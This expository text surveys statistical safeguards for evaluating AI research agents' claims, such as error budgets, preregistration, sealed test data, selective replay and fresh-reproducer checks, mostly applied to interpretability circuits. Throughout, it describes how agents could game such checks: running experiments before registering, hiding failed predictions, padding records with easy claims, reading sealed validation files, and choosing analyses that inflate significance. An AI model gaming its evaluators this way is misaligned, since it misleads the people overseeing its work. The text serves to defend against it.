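Some claims have no single obvious test. An agent might claim that a group of attention heads copies the remaining name, and test this by patching the heads, disabling them and examining what they attend to. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that combines such tests while keeping the hypothesis fixed.

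In POPPER, one language-model agent designs a test and another runs it and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, 0.5/√p in the published example, and multiplies the e-values. At a 10% error rate, it accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 10.

In that example, the hypothesis was that a gene called ZAP70 regulates an immune-system protein. The first test had a p-value of 1, which cut the evidence to 0.5, and the second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The third test gave no result. After the fourth, which had a p-value of 0.00047, the evidence, a running product, was 30.78. That figure implies that POPPER counted the missing result as a p-value of 1 and halved the evidence. This rule is sensible because an agent that could drop failed runs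 without penalty could also drop unfavourable ones.

POPPER therefore spends one error allowance on one hypothesis, however many tests it runs. The probability of accepting a false hypothesis is at most 10% under these conditions:

- if the main null is true, so is the null of every test;
- each test is valid given the data from earlier tests;
- the decision to stop depends only on results so far.

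To meet the second condition, POPPER shows the designing agent only a description of each dataset, such as its column names. A separate language model checks that each test is relevant, which helps meet the first. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that no hypothesis was true, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of hypotheses on three benchmarks. The multiplication can't make up for badly designed tests. Without the relevance checker, the rates rose to 13.4%, 34.0% and 30.0%, and with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the full system accepted 78% on one benchmark.

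A circuit evaluator could easily violate the first condition. Suppose the claim is that a circuit works on all five withheld templates, and the evaluator multiplies the evidence from a test on each. If the circuit works on four templates and fails on the fifth, the claim is false, but the first four tests could still push the product far past the threshold. The product is evidence only that the circuit works on at least one template. The evaluator should instead require the capital for each template to reach 20 separately. The 5% doesn't have to be divided among the templates, because a false claim can pass only if the circuit passes the test on a template where it fails to work.

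### Budgets for a stream of claims

An agent that works for weeks will submit many different claims, and we may not know in advance how many. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that search for profitable trading rules. Its protocol, Promote, keeps a permanent ledger of every rule the agent proposes.

When the agent proposes a rule, the ledger records a fingerprint of its code and settings and gives the rule a share of a lifetime budget of 1. A rule with share s passes when its capital reaches 1/(0.05 × s), so a rule with 1/24 of the budget needs 480. Only returns after registration count. If the agent changes the rule in any way, the new version needs its own share and starts with none of the old version's evidence. Abandoning a rule doesn't return its share to the budget. The agent has at most a 5% chance of ever promoting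 a rule whose average score after costs was never positive, however it chooses its rules and however long it watches them.

Benhamou and colleagues tested this on 3,000 simulated research programmes in which every return was random. The agent registered whichever candidate rules had recently done well. With ordinary significance tests, repeated as data arrived, 93% of programmes promoted at least one worthless rule. E-value tests with a threshold of 20 for every rule corrected for repeated looks at the data but not for the number of rules, and reduced this to 18%. The ledger corrected for both and reduced it to 1.8%.

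It is also slow. In another simulation, Benhamou and colleagues gave one of 24 rules a real advantage worth 14.4% a year before costs. The rule passed in 70% of runs, typically after about nine years of daily returns. Circuits are much easier to test, since one with a recovery of 0.97 could reach a capital of 480 in about 180 pairs. A trading rule may also stop working after it passes, whereas a circuit's population mean stays the same as long as the network and the test distribution do.

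#### Earning back part of the budget

Promote never restores the error budget a claim has used. An evaluator who can tolerate a few false claims can use a less strict method that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) builds one such method, LORD, into software for research agents.

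LORD starts with a small error budget. Each test uses part of the budget to set a threshold that the p-value must not exceed, and some is added back whenever a hypothesis passes. In an illustrative sequence, the first threshold was 0.00027 and the first hypothesis passed, which raised the second threshold to 0.00247. The second hypothesis had a p-value of 0.048, so it failed, although it would have passed an ordinary 5% test. If the p-values are valid and independent, the false discovery rate stays at or below the target after any fixed number of tests.

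The programming language in Sargsyan's system rejects any program that tests a hypothesis without updating the error budget. Each hypothesis has its own validation data, and fixed code outside the agent's control runs the statistical test. Sargsyan also tested a sandbox, not yet connected to the main system, that removes the validation file from the environment where the agent's code runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was instructed to load any validation data it could find, its code read the file in every valid trial without the sandbox and in none with it.

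In simulations of 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true, testing each at the 5% significance level gave a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD reduced this rate to 1.1%, well below the 5% target, but also reduced the share of true effects detected from 64% to 29%.

An error budget can't correct invalid p-values. When Sargsyan compared methods for improving a wine classifier, a test that treated overlapping data as independent gave three of the methods p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass LORD. A valid test on separate data gave those three methods p-values of 0.125 or more.

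LORD's guarantee also doesn't cover arbitrarily dependent p-values, which may arise if the evaluator scores several overlapping circuits on the same pairs. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares alternatives based on e-values. One, e-LOND, allows any dependence but tends to miss more true effects. The paper's own method, e-LORD, requires each e-value to be valid given the earlier decisions. Accepted claims don't refill its budget, but they reduce the evidence that later claims need.

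#### Side effects of changing a model

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use error budgets in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. The interventions are lasting changes to a model, such as further training, rather than patching. For each group of related prompts, one language model reads responses from the original and modified models and proposes a difference between them. A second then uses that description to judge which model wrote each held-out response.

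The pipeline uses its error budget all at once for the final report. After collecting the hypotheses for a dataset, it applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares their p-values as a group and aims to keep the expected share of false hypotheses among those it accepts at 5% or less. An optional feature keeps a running list of validated hypotheses during the search, using an online method called SAFFRON. The pipeline periodically summarises the themes found so far and asks for hypotheses about something else.

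For a Llama model retrained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline validated an average of 108 of 135 hypotheses on one set of prompts. At a 5% false discovery rate, about five of the 108 could be false. A true hypothesis may describe only a small difference. For the weakest validated one, the judging model ranked a response from one model above a response from the other only about 59% of the time, where chance is 50%.

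### Any false claim, or a limited share of them

The choice of error limit can change how much evidence an evaluator needs. Suppose an agent submits 20 claims. To keep the probability of accepting any false claim at 5%, the evaluator must require a capital of 400 for each. The e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, e-BH, limits the false discovery rate to 5% instead. It ranks the claims by capital and accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th claim has at least 400/k. If ten claims have at least 40 each, it accepts all ten. A circuit that scores 0.97 on every pair reaches a capital of 40 after 108 pairs and 400 after 175.

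*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested e-BH on language-model agents that search for patterns in other models' behaviour. Without e-BH, the agents' methods had false discovery rates between 40% and 95%. The researchers then reserved half of each agent's queries for testing its hypotheses on new outputs and applied e-BH with a 10% target. The rate fell to around the target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. To recover some of the lost discoveries, the researchers designed DISCO, a method that adjusts to the number of hypotheses actually tested. DISCO requires that whatever chooses the next hypothesis see only a broad range for each e-value, not the exact number.

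Limiting the expected share of false claims makes sense when an agent labels hundreds of components and researchers will check the important ones later. It has no advantage over limiting the probability of a false acceptance when an agent keeps revising one circuit and stops at the first version that passes. The agent then accepts only one claim, so the share of false claims is either 0 or 100%, and its expected value equals that probability.

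An agent can also exploit a limit on the share of accepted claims that are false. It could submit five doubtful claims along with 95 that are almost certain to pass, such as that patching all 144 heads restores at least half of the behaviour. If all five doubtful claims pass and are false, only 5% of the accepted claims are false, but those five could be the only important ones. Under LORD, accepting the easy claims would also increase the error budget for the doubtful ones. An evaluator can prevent this by giving the important claims a separate budget that limits the probability of falsely accepting any of them.

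## Registering predictions before the experiment

An error budget limits how often false claims pass only if everyone has agreed beforehand what would make a claim false. Suppose a circuit has a mean recovery of 0.97 on four withheld templates and 0.81 on the fifth. The agent could report success on "most templates", drop the fifth because its sentences are odd, or switch to a metric on which all five look fine. In each case, the agent would be choosing its conclusion after seeing the result, even though the test data were sealed and the intervals are valid.

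In preregistration, researchers commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect the data. For a circuit claim, the registration specifies the predicted effect, its direction and size, the metric, the rule for excluding prompt pairs, the controls, and the result that would refute the claim.

### Choices a holdout leaves open

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for IOI in GPT-2 Small. It ran automated circuit discovery under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. The settings included the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the metric and the sample of prompts. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers dominate it.

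Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the rate fell to 27.1%. These figures exclude the more than half of combinations that produced no circuit.

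Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement most, to 59.4%, while fixing the sample of prompts reduced it only to 73.1%. So an evaluator who seals 1,000 prompt pairs but doesn't fix the metric or the ablation has controlled the choice that mattered least in this study.

### A registration for the IOI claim

Suppose the agent's circuit has seven heads, and the agent claims a role for two of them, which it calls repetition heads. The thresholds below are illustrative.

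| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Claim | In GPT-2 Small, the seven heads in the claim file produce the IOI behaviour. The two repetition heads signal that some name has been repeated, but not which one. |
| Test data | 1,000 valid prompt pairs from each of five withheld templates, drawn after registration |
| Metric | Recovery of the logit difference, clipped for each pair and then averaged |
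| Prediction 1 | With swapped-name corruption, patching all seven heads gives a mean recovery of at least 0.90 on every template. |
| Prediction 2 | Patching only the repetition heads gives a mean recovery of at most 0.10 with a swapped name and at least 0.20 with a third name, over all templates together. |
| Control | With swapped-name corruption, patching seven other heads, drawn at random from the same layers for each pair, gives a mean recovery of at most 0.30 over all templates. |
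| Exclusions | Replace a pair if either corruption lowers the intact network's logit difference by less than 1.0. If a template needs more than 50 replacements, the test is void. |
| Failed runs | Score 0 where the prediction is "at least" and 1 where it is "at most". |
| Intervals | Eight Hoeffding intervals with 95% joint confidence: ±0.054 for one template, ±0.024 for all five together |
| Verdict | A prediction is supported if its whole interval lies on the predicted side of the threshold, refuted if the whole interval lies on the other side, and otherwise undecided. |
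| Consequences | The circuit claim fails if prediction 1 is refuted on any template or the control prediction is refuted. If either half of prediction 2 is refuted, the agent withdraws the role. |
| History | 212 circuits tried on discovery data; no earlier registrations |
| Files | Hashes of the claim file, the network's weights and the scoring code |
| Other analyses | Exploratory |

The exclusion rule depends only on the intact network, so nobody can use it to remove pairs where the circuit did badly. Failed runs always count against the claim.

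A prediction is better evidence when rival explanations imply a different result. Prediction 2 tests whether the heads identify the repeated name or respond to any repeated name, which the main recovery score can't distinguish. Heads that respond to any repeated name should matter only with the third-name corruption, whereas heads that identify the repeated name should have a substantial effect with both corruptions.

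Here is a vague registration for the same experiment:

> We predict that the claimed heads are important for indirect object identification. Patching them should restore much of the behaviour on most templates, and the repetition heads should contribute when a name is repeated.

The next table applies both registrations to some possible results. Each row assumes that anything it doesn't mention came out as predicted.

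| Result | Full registration | Vague registration |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of 0.97 on every template | Supported | Supported |
| 0.97 on four templates, 0.81 on the fifth | Circuit claim refuted | Supported, since four of five is "most" |
| 0.93 on every template | Undecided | Supported |
| Repetition heads alone recover 0.12 with either corruption | Role refuted | Supported, since they "contribute" |
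| 0.60 for the claimed heads, 0.55 for random ones | Circuit claim refuted | Supported, since 0.60 is "much" |

Only a result near zero would clearly contradict a vague prediction of an effect. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an interpretability study, explains that it set numerical pass marks before its analysis so that a claim that missed its mark would fail, and nobody could quietly replace it with a weaker one.

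### Vaccaro's template

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, ICML 2026) argues for preregistering behavioural experiments in which AI agents are the participants, such as economic games played by language models. It lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust until a desired result appears. They fall into seven groups: choosing the agent, its software environment, the prompts, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting.

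To show the effect of these choices, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the measured anchoring ranged from negative to stronger than is typical in people. A researcher could have picked several models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

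Under the proposed template, researchers must specify exact model versions, verbatim prompts, outcome measures, statistical tests, decision rules and exclusion criteria. They must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried, and attest that data collection has not begun.

In a circuit test, the agent is the experimenter and the network is the subject, but much of the template carries over.

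| Item in Vaccaro's template | Counterpart in a circuit test |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Hash of the network's weights |
| Verbatim prompts | Templates, lists of names and corruption rule |
| Outcome measure | Formula for recovery, including clipping and averaging |
| Handling of refusals and malformed answers | Handling of failed runs and pairs with little behaviour |
| Pilot history | Circuits tried and earlier registrations |
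| Planned robustness checks | Every corruption and intervention to be tested, all to be reported |

A circuit registration needs details that a behavioural one doesn't, such as the word positions to patch and what replaces the activations outside the circuit. It can mostly omit sampling temperature, retries and rules for interpreting answers, because recovery is computed directly from logits. Those details matter if a language model grades the agent's written explanations.

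### Registrations in practice

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, ran three registered studies of whether the internal activations of neural networks trained on simulated fluid flow are organised around physical quantities. In the second and third studies, the data-loading code opened a sealed test set only when called by the frozen evaluation script, and only if the registration had been committed to the project's version history and not modified since. Modgil also committed a hash of every trained model before opening the data.

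The first study relied on a promise to use the test data only once. The one amendment to its registration, made seven minutes after the original and before any evaluation, limited a rule for choosing between models to the models it made sense for. The other two registrations had no amendments.

The third study looked for directions in a network's activations that change one property of the flow it produces. The registration required such a direction for spectral shape, roughly the balance between large and small swirls, in at least four of five newly trained networks. The chosen search rule found one in three of the five. Modgil noticed afterwards that a second rule failed on different networks, so the two rules together had found a direction in all five. The paper reports this but does not count it toward the verdict, because combining the rules gives each network two attempts. Without the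 registration, "five out of five" could easily have become the main result.

The lock mainly prevents careless use of the test data. Someone who controls the computer can edit the loading code or regenerate the data from the simulator's saved settings. An AI coding agent also drafted the registrations for Modgil's approval and wrote the evaluation code. To restrain an agent that might cheat, the evaluator should run the lock on a machine the agent can't access.

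#### Ledgers of predictions

A ledger keeps a long project's many predictions in one place, with their dates and outcomes. In *Coverage, Not Credit*, Ge (2026) tested whether a method for tuning AI agents works better when it concentrates on the part of the agent that caused the failures. Ge's ledger contains 28 scored predictions, of which 19 held and nine failed. In one of the nine, a tuning scheme did worse than predicted, and working out why led Ge to a better explanation, based on how often a scheme skipped the part that most needed tuning.

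Ge describes the count as bookkeeping rather than a success rate, because some predictions were much easier to satisfy than others. One prediction was that concentrating on the failing part, with a statistical correction added, would beat tuning all the parts equally by no more than 0.01. The concentrated method scored 0.024 lower than equal tuning, a statistically significant loss that nobody had predicted. The prediction was still recorded as a hit, because it set only an upper limit on the gain.

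Other ledgers have similar proportions of failures. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, report that 34 of 106 predictions about AI agents' memory systems did not hold. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), seven of 14 predictions held, four failed and three had mixed results. These rates mostly reflect how bold the predictions were, so readers can't use them to rank the projects. The ledgers are useful because they let readers see the failures.

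A ledger also needs a category for invalid tests. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied how small language models learn a grammatical rule and later lose it. They predicted that certain edits to the training data would destroy the rule, but agreed not to score an edit if it also damaged unrelated abilities. One edit destroyed the rule in all three runs, as predicted, but damaged unrelated abilities in two of them, so they didn't count it as a success.

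### What a file hash proves

If a researcher publishes the hash of a registration file today and the file itself next month, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed the file in between. Publishing the hash somewhere the researcher doesn't control, such as a public registry, also proves that the file existed by the date the hash was published.

A hash stored only in the researcher's own records doesn't prove when the prediction was written. Version-control software such as Git normally takes its dates from the user's computer, and the user can set them by hand or rewrite the history. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes its timestamps and hashes as local records, not a third-party registry.

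Even a properly dated hash doesn't show that the experiment came later, or that the researcher registered only one prediction. An agent could publish the hashes of 100 predictions and reveal only the one that turned out right.

A hash may also fail to keep a short prediction secret. If the only unknown part of a file is which three heads it names, another agent can hash all 487,344 possibilities and find the match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

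### Registering after the fact

The most serious objection to preregistration is that an agent with access to the network can run the experiment before registering its prediction. Scoring 1,000 pairs on GPT-2 Small takes seconds, so the agent could measure a recovery of 0.97 and then register a prediction of at least 0.90. It could also register many predictions and report only the successful ones.

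Vaccaro discusses an argument by Horton and colleagues that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The reply is that registration matters more for such experiments, because they make it easier to search for a favourable result. This risk is real, but registration alone doesn't stop an agent from searching first and registering its prediction afterwards.

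One safeguard is to let the agent use the network only through the evaluator's software, which can log every run. The evaluator can then check whether the agent ran the experiment before registering its prediction, without having to trust the agent's account of its pilot work. But GPT-2 Small's weights are public, so an agent with access to another computer could run the experiment there without it being logged.

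The evaluator can deal with selective reporting by numbering every registration, testing each one automatically and publishing all the results. The error budget then covers the failures as well as the successes. This works only if the evaluator can recognise an agent that returns under another name, and it doesn't stop an agent from padding its record with easy predictions.

Drawing the test pairs after registration keeps the score valid even if the agent has already tried the experiment on other pairs. But after such a trial, a correct prediction no longer supports the agent's explanation, because the agent can predict an effect it has measured without understanding the mechanism.

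### Testing explanations by what they predict

To test an explanation, the evaluator needs experiments whose results the predictor can't look up. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes such a test. Its system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in language models, investigates it by editing prompts, and explains it in terms of the prompt rather than a circuit.

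In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output for a short function. The function returns numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2, but the model answered 2 to 9. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and CHIVE's investigating agent suspected that these names caused the error. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one.

CHIVE works in four steps:

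1. It samples 30 responses to each prompt.
2. A language model flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question for detecting it, which stays fixed from then on.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, which made the claim true, or by at most 15, which made it false. The false claims were still plausible, since the investigating agent had chosen to test those edits.

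Another agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of three interpretability tools that describe a network's activations. Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the agent gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. Compared with using the conversation alone, the tools changed this figure by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings tried on 1,294 claims about Gemma, and every 95% interval included zero.

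The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. They sometimes helped the agent and sometimes misled it. Karvonen and colleagues conclude in their blog post that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence. A co-author, commenting on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, called the experiment a fair test but not the strongest case for interpretability. The tools might do better on questions that prompt edits can't easily answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

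The finding doesn't apply to activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because a predictor that could intervene on the network might approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result.

An evaluator could adapt the design to IOI. After the agent registers its explanation, the evaluator draws 200 random sets of heads and gives the explanation to a predictor with no access to the network. The predictor estimates the recovery from patching each set. The evaluator compares the predictor's errors with those of a simple baseline, such as a regression fitted to the agent's discovery experiments. If the regression predicts equally well, the test provides no evidence that the explanation adds anything to the data from those experiments.

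### Exploration and amendments

Registration applies only to the final test, so the agent can still explore its discovery data freely. Vaccaro makes the same point in reply to concerns that registration would discourage unexpected discoveries. A surprise is still worth reporting if the researcher labels it as exploratory, and a registered follow-up can confirm it.

The larger drawback is that registration can commit a researcher to an analysis that turns out to be poor. Mahale registered a comparison between the discovered circuits and random circuits of the same sizes. With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits produced less consistent statements than the random ones. Comparing circuits of one size at a time reversed this result, because very large random circuits always produce the same statement. Mahale reported both results and explained why the registered one was misleading.

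Amendments let researchers correct a plan without hiding the change. Mahale kept an append-only file of deviations, recording whether each decision came before or after the result it affected. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* kept the full text of every version of its plan. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) added two experiments as dated amendments before running them, and labelled the controls added during revision as post hoc.

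The agent can amend any part of the registration for the IOI claim before the evaluator draws the test pairs, as long as both versions stay on record. Once the results are in, even a sensible change makes the analysis exploratory. If the circuit fails on the fifth template and the agent finds an extra head that repairs it, the repaired circuit is a new claim that needs a new registration, a new share of the error budget and templates the agent hasn't seen.

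## Rerunning the agent to detect overfitting

Registration, sealed tests and error budgets have to be in place before the final test. But sometimes an evaluator receives a finished investigation, in which the agent has already seen all the data, chosen its claim and reported a result, and no new data are available. If a person had done the work, the evaluator could only ask how they arrived at the claim, because a person can't forget the results and start again.

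An evaluator can rerun an agent with no memory of its first attempt. A language model's parameters don't change during use, so a new session carries nothing over from the last one unless the software saves notes and feeds them back in. The evaluator can restore the original files and instructions, change the data, and see whether the agent makes the same claim.

### Selective replay

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) uses this to correct the p-values that coding agents report. An agent receives a dataset and a question, tries some analyses, and reports one of them with its p-value. The p-value would be valid if the agent had chosen the analysis without looking at the data. If the agent favors analyses whose p-values happen to be small, it reports small p-values too often.

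The selection multiplier measures this preference. For a reported p-value u, it is

multiplier = P(agent picks the analysis, given that its p-value is at most u) / P(agent picks the analysis)

where both probabilities refer to data on which the null hypothesis is true. The corrected p-value is u times the multiplier. An agent that always reported the smallest of 20 independent p-values would have a multiplier of nearly 20 for small u, while an agent that ignored the results would have a multiplier of 1.

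To estimate the multiplier, the evaluator:

1. draws random subsamples of the original data;
2. runs the agent's final code on each one to get a p-value for the original analysis;
3. sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where this p-value is at most u, and the rest;
4. starts a fresh agent on subsamples from both groups, with the original instructions, and counts how often it picks the original analysis.

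Suppose the agent reported p = 0.02. In the replays, the agent picks the same analysis on 60 of 100 favourable subsamples and on 15 of 100 others. If the null hypothesis is true, only 2% of datasets are favourable, so the overall probability of picking the analysis is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.15 = 0.159. The multiplier is 0.60/0.159, or about 3.8, so the corrected p-value is about 0.075.

Sorting the subsamples first saves time, because running the finished code is much faster than replaying the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run. The subsamples also have to look like genuine datasets. In early trials, agents noticed that the documentation gave a different sample size from the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two, so Gunsilius and colleagues changed the documentation to match the data.

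#### False positives before and after correction

Gunsilius and colleagues tested how often agents report effects that don't exist. They simulated datasets from trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" from each. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result for 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol for 88% and GPT-6-Luna for 98%. An analysis fixed in advance would find a significant result in about 5%.

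The excess false positives came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data, not from the agents' code. Programs that GPT-6-Luna had written in related simulations gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time when the researchers ran them on new data with no effect.

The table shows how selective replay affected GPT-6-Luna's results. A result counts as significant after correction only if the upper confidence limit for the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

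| Data | Datasets | Significant as reported | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Data from three published studies, with a placebo treatment | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trials, employment raised by 6.2 points | 99 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trials, employment raised by 9.6 points | 99 | 100% | 87.9% |

The first row used 640 replays per dataset. For 19 of its 99 analyses, no replay picked the original analysis again, so the method had nothing to estimate and counted the result as not significant. Excluding those 19 leaves five false positives in 80, or 6%, so the correction does not depend on counting them as not significant. The correction also misses real effects. A test of employment specified in advance would have detected the smaller effect 79% of the time and the larger one 99% of the time.

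The method assumes stable selection, meaning that the multiplier on small subsamples is at least as large as the one on the full data, apart from an error that vanishes as the dataset grows. This assumption could fail if a difference between two analyses is visible with 2,000 participants but not with 200, because the difference would then influence the original choice but not the replays. Running more replays would only measure the wrong multiplier more precisely. The method also assumes that the agent picks the analysis reasonably often and accurately describes what it did.

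An evaluator can't measure the multiplier once for each model and reuse it. On data from a 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, GPT-6-Luna had a multiplier of 1.72, which raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the same data, despite its 74% false-positive rate in the simulated trials.

#### Why the agents' own corrections fell short

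The agents often noticed that they had run many tests and tried to correct for this. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Selective replay gave a p-value of 0.053.

Holm's method requires a list of tests that is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis the agent might have reported. GPT-6.1-Sol counted only the tests it ran. On subsamples of the same data, its count varied from 6 to 194, and between 25% and 36% of its replays chose an analysis not among the original 26. The error bounds for circuit claims must also cover claims the agent never submitted.

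Having the agent list more analyses would not have made the correction useful. The replays produced 129 distinct analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for just 38 tests would raise a p-value of 0.027 to 1. The agent's list was too short for the correction to guarantee anything, but correcting for it was still enough to make the result non-significant. Selective replay penalises the result only for how strongly the choice of analysis depended on the data.

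The agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. In the simulated trials with no effect, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings, while the other three models corrected nearly all of theirs. But no agent returned the corrected p-value as its main result, and only 7% to 25% of each model's reports on significant findings gave it in their opening.

### The fresh-reproducer test

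Bertran and colleagues use resetting differently. After one agent has used validation scores to search for a good model, a second agent reads its logs and summarises the winning strategy in a very short message. A third agent, the reproducer, receives the message and the training data, but not the validation data, the original code or the logs. It trains a model from the message without searching for better settings.

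The reproducer should recover the original gain if it came from a good strategy, but not if it came from quirks of the validation set. The message has little room to describe those quirks, and the reproducer has no validation data to fit.

In the ordinary runs, the researchers tested 41 checkpoints, each a point where the original agent had reached a new best validation score. With messages of at most 32 tokens, the reproducer beat the original score or came within 5% of it at 38 checkpoints. Raising the limit to 64 tokens did not change that total. All three failures were on image classification tasks, where the messages left out important details. Reproducers given a blank message did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so general knowledge of machine learning could not explain the later gains.

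They then applied the test to the runs where they had pushed agents to overfit, using messages of up to 128 tokens. They flagged a checkpoint if the original validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. The test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints, a sensitivity of 100%, and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64, a specificity of 91%.

These figures probably overstate how well the test would detect adaptive overfitting, because those agents had trained on the validation examples. An agent that sees only scores would probably produce a smaller gap, which would be harder to detect. False alarms also make up a larger share of flagged claims when overfitting is rare. If one claim in 20 were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, only about 36% of the flagged claims would really be overfitted.

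Passing the test doesn't provide a confidence interval for the original model either, because the guarantee from the short message covers only the model the reproducer trained.

### Adapting both methods to circuits

Neither experiment involved circuits, so the versions below are proposals. An evaluator who can generate new prompt pairs has little need for these proposals to check the score, because testing the claimed circuit on 1,000 new pairs is more direct and takes less compute. The proposals are worth considering when data are scarce.

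#### Replaying a circuit search

For selective replay, the evaluator would subsample everything the agent saw, including the holdout if the agent received answers from it. Each replay would repeat the whole investigation, with the evaluator answering queries from the subsampled holdout. If the claim covers templates in general, the evaluator should draw whole templates and keep all the pairs in each. Gunsilius and colleagues did the equivalent with survey data, drawing 16 of 46 countries at a time and keeping every respondent in each. Fifteen IOI templates are probably too few, because the theory requires subsamples that are large but still small compared with the full dataset.

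The evaluator also needs p-values that are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true, because the correction assumes this. A t-test of whether mean recovery equals 0.90 comes close to this with enough pairs, but Hoeffding's inequality gives p-values that are too large.

The hardest decision is when to count two circuits as the same. Requiring exactly the same heads is the safest rule, but an agent choosing freely among 144 heads might never pick the same set twice. A looser rule, such as sharing 90% of the heads, would produce more matches but wouldn't detect an agent choosing among nearly identical circuits, which is how the agent in the earlier tidying example got a false pass. Every version of that circuit could count as a match, so the multiplier might be close to 1 even though the score was inflated.

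A better solution is to limit the agent's choices before the search starts, for instance by asking it to choose from a fixed list of candidate circuits. Exact matches would then be common enough to count.

Replaying an interpretability agent would also take many tool calls. One pass over the IOI circuit takes about 256, so 640 replays would take about 164,000.

#### Passing on a method for finding the circuit

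In a fresh-reproducer test for circuits, the message should describe how to find the circuit without naming any heads. The instructions might be to keep heads that raise recovery by at least 0.01 when patched on third-name prompts, then add the earlier heads those heads depend on. If the message named the heads, the reproducer would submit the same circuit and get the same inflated score.

A token limit alone doesn't prevent this, because a 32-token message can carry about 500 bits, far more than the 95 needed to name 26 heads. The evaluator should therefore reject messages that contain head indices or rules for particular prompts.

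The reproducer would use the message and the discovery data to build its own circuit, and the evaluator would score both circuits on the original holdout. Similar scores would suggest that the original result was not just luck, even if the two circuits shared few heads. But so little overlap would give the evaluator a new reason to doubt that either circuit is the complete mechanism.

The 5% threshold is too lenient to detect small gains in a circuit's score. If the tidied circuit scored 0.916 and the reproducer's scored 0.88, the difference would be 4%, so the test wouldn't flag it. A stricter threshold would, but it would also flag good circuits whenever the reproducer overlooked a head. To choose a threshold, the evaluator could first run the test on circuits found without holdout feedback, where a gap can't be due to overfitting.

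A control with a blank message is especially important for IOI because a reproducer that can recall the published circuit may match the original score without using the message.

### Reviewing research by running its code

A second agent can also look for problems in the investigation itself. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a reviewer based on Claude Code that runs the code behind interpretability research. The paper tests it on 30 projects: ten agent replications of published work, ten open-ended agent investigations, and ten projects by human researchers.

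MechEvalAgent checks whether the conclusions match the results and whether the code works. It then gives the plan and code to a fresh session of the same model and asks it to repeat the experiment. The new session doesn't see the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the two sets of results, allowing numbers to differ by up to 5%. Finally, MechEvalAgent tests whether the finding holds on another model and on new data.

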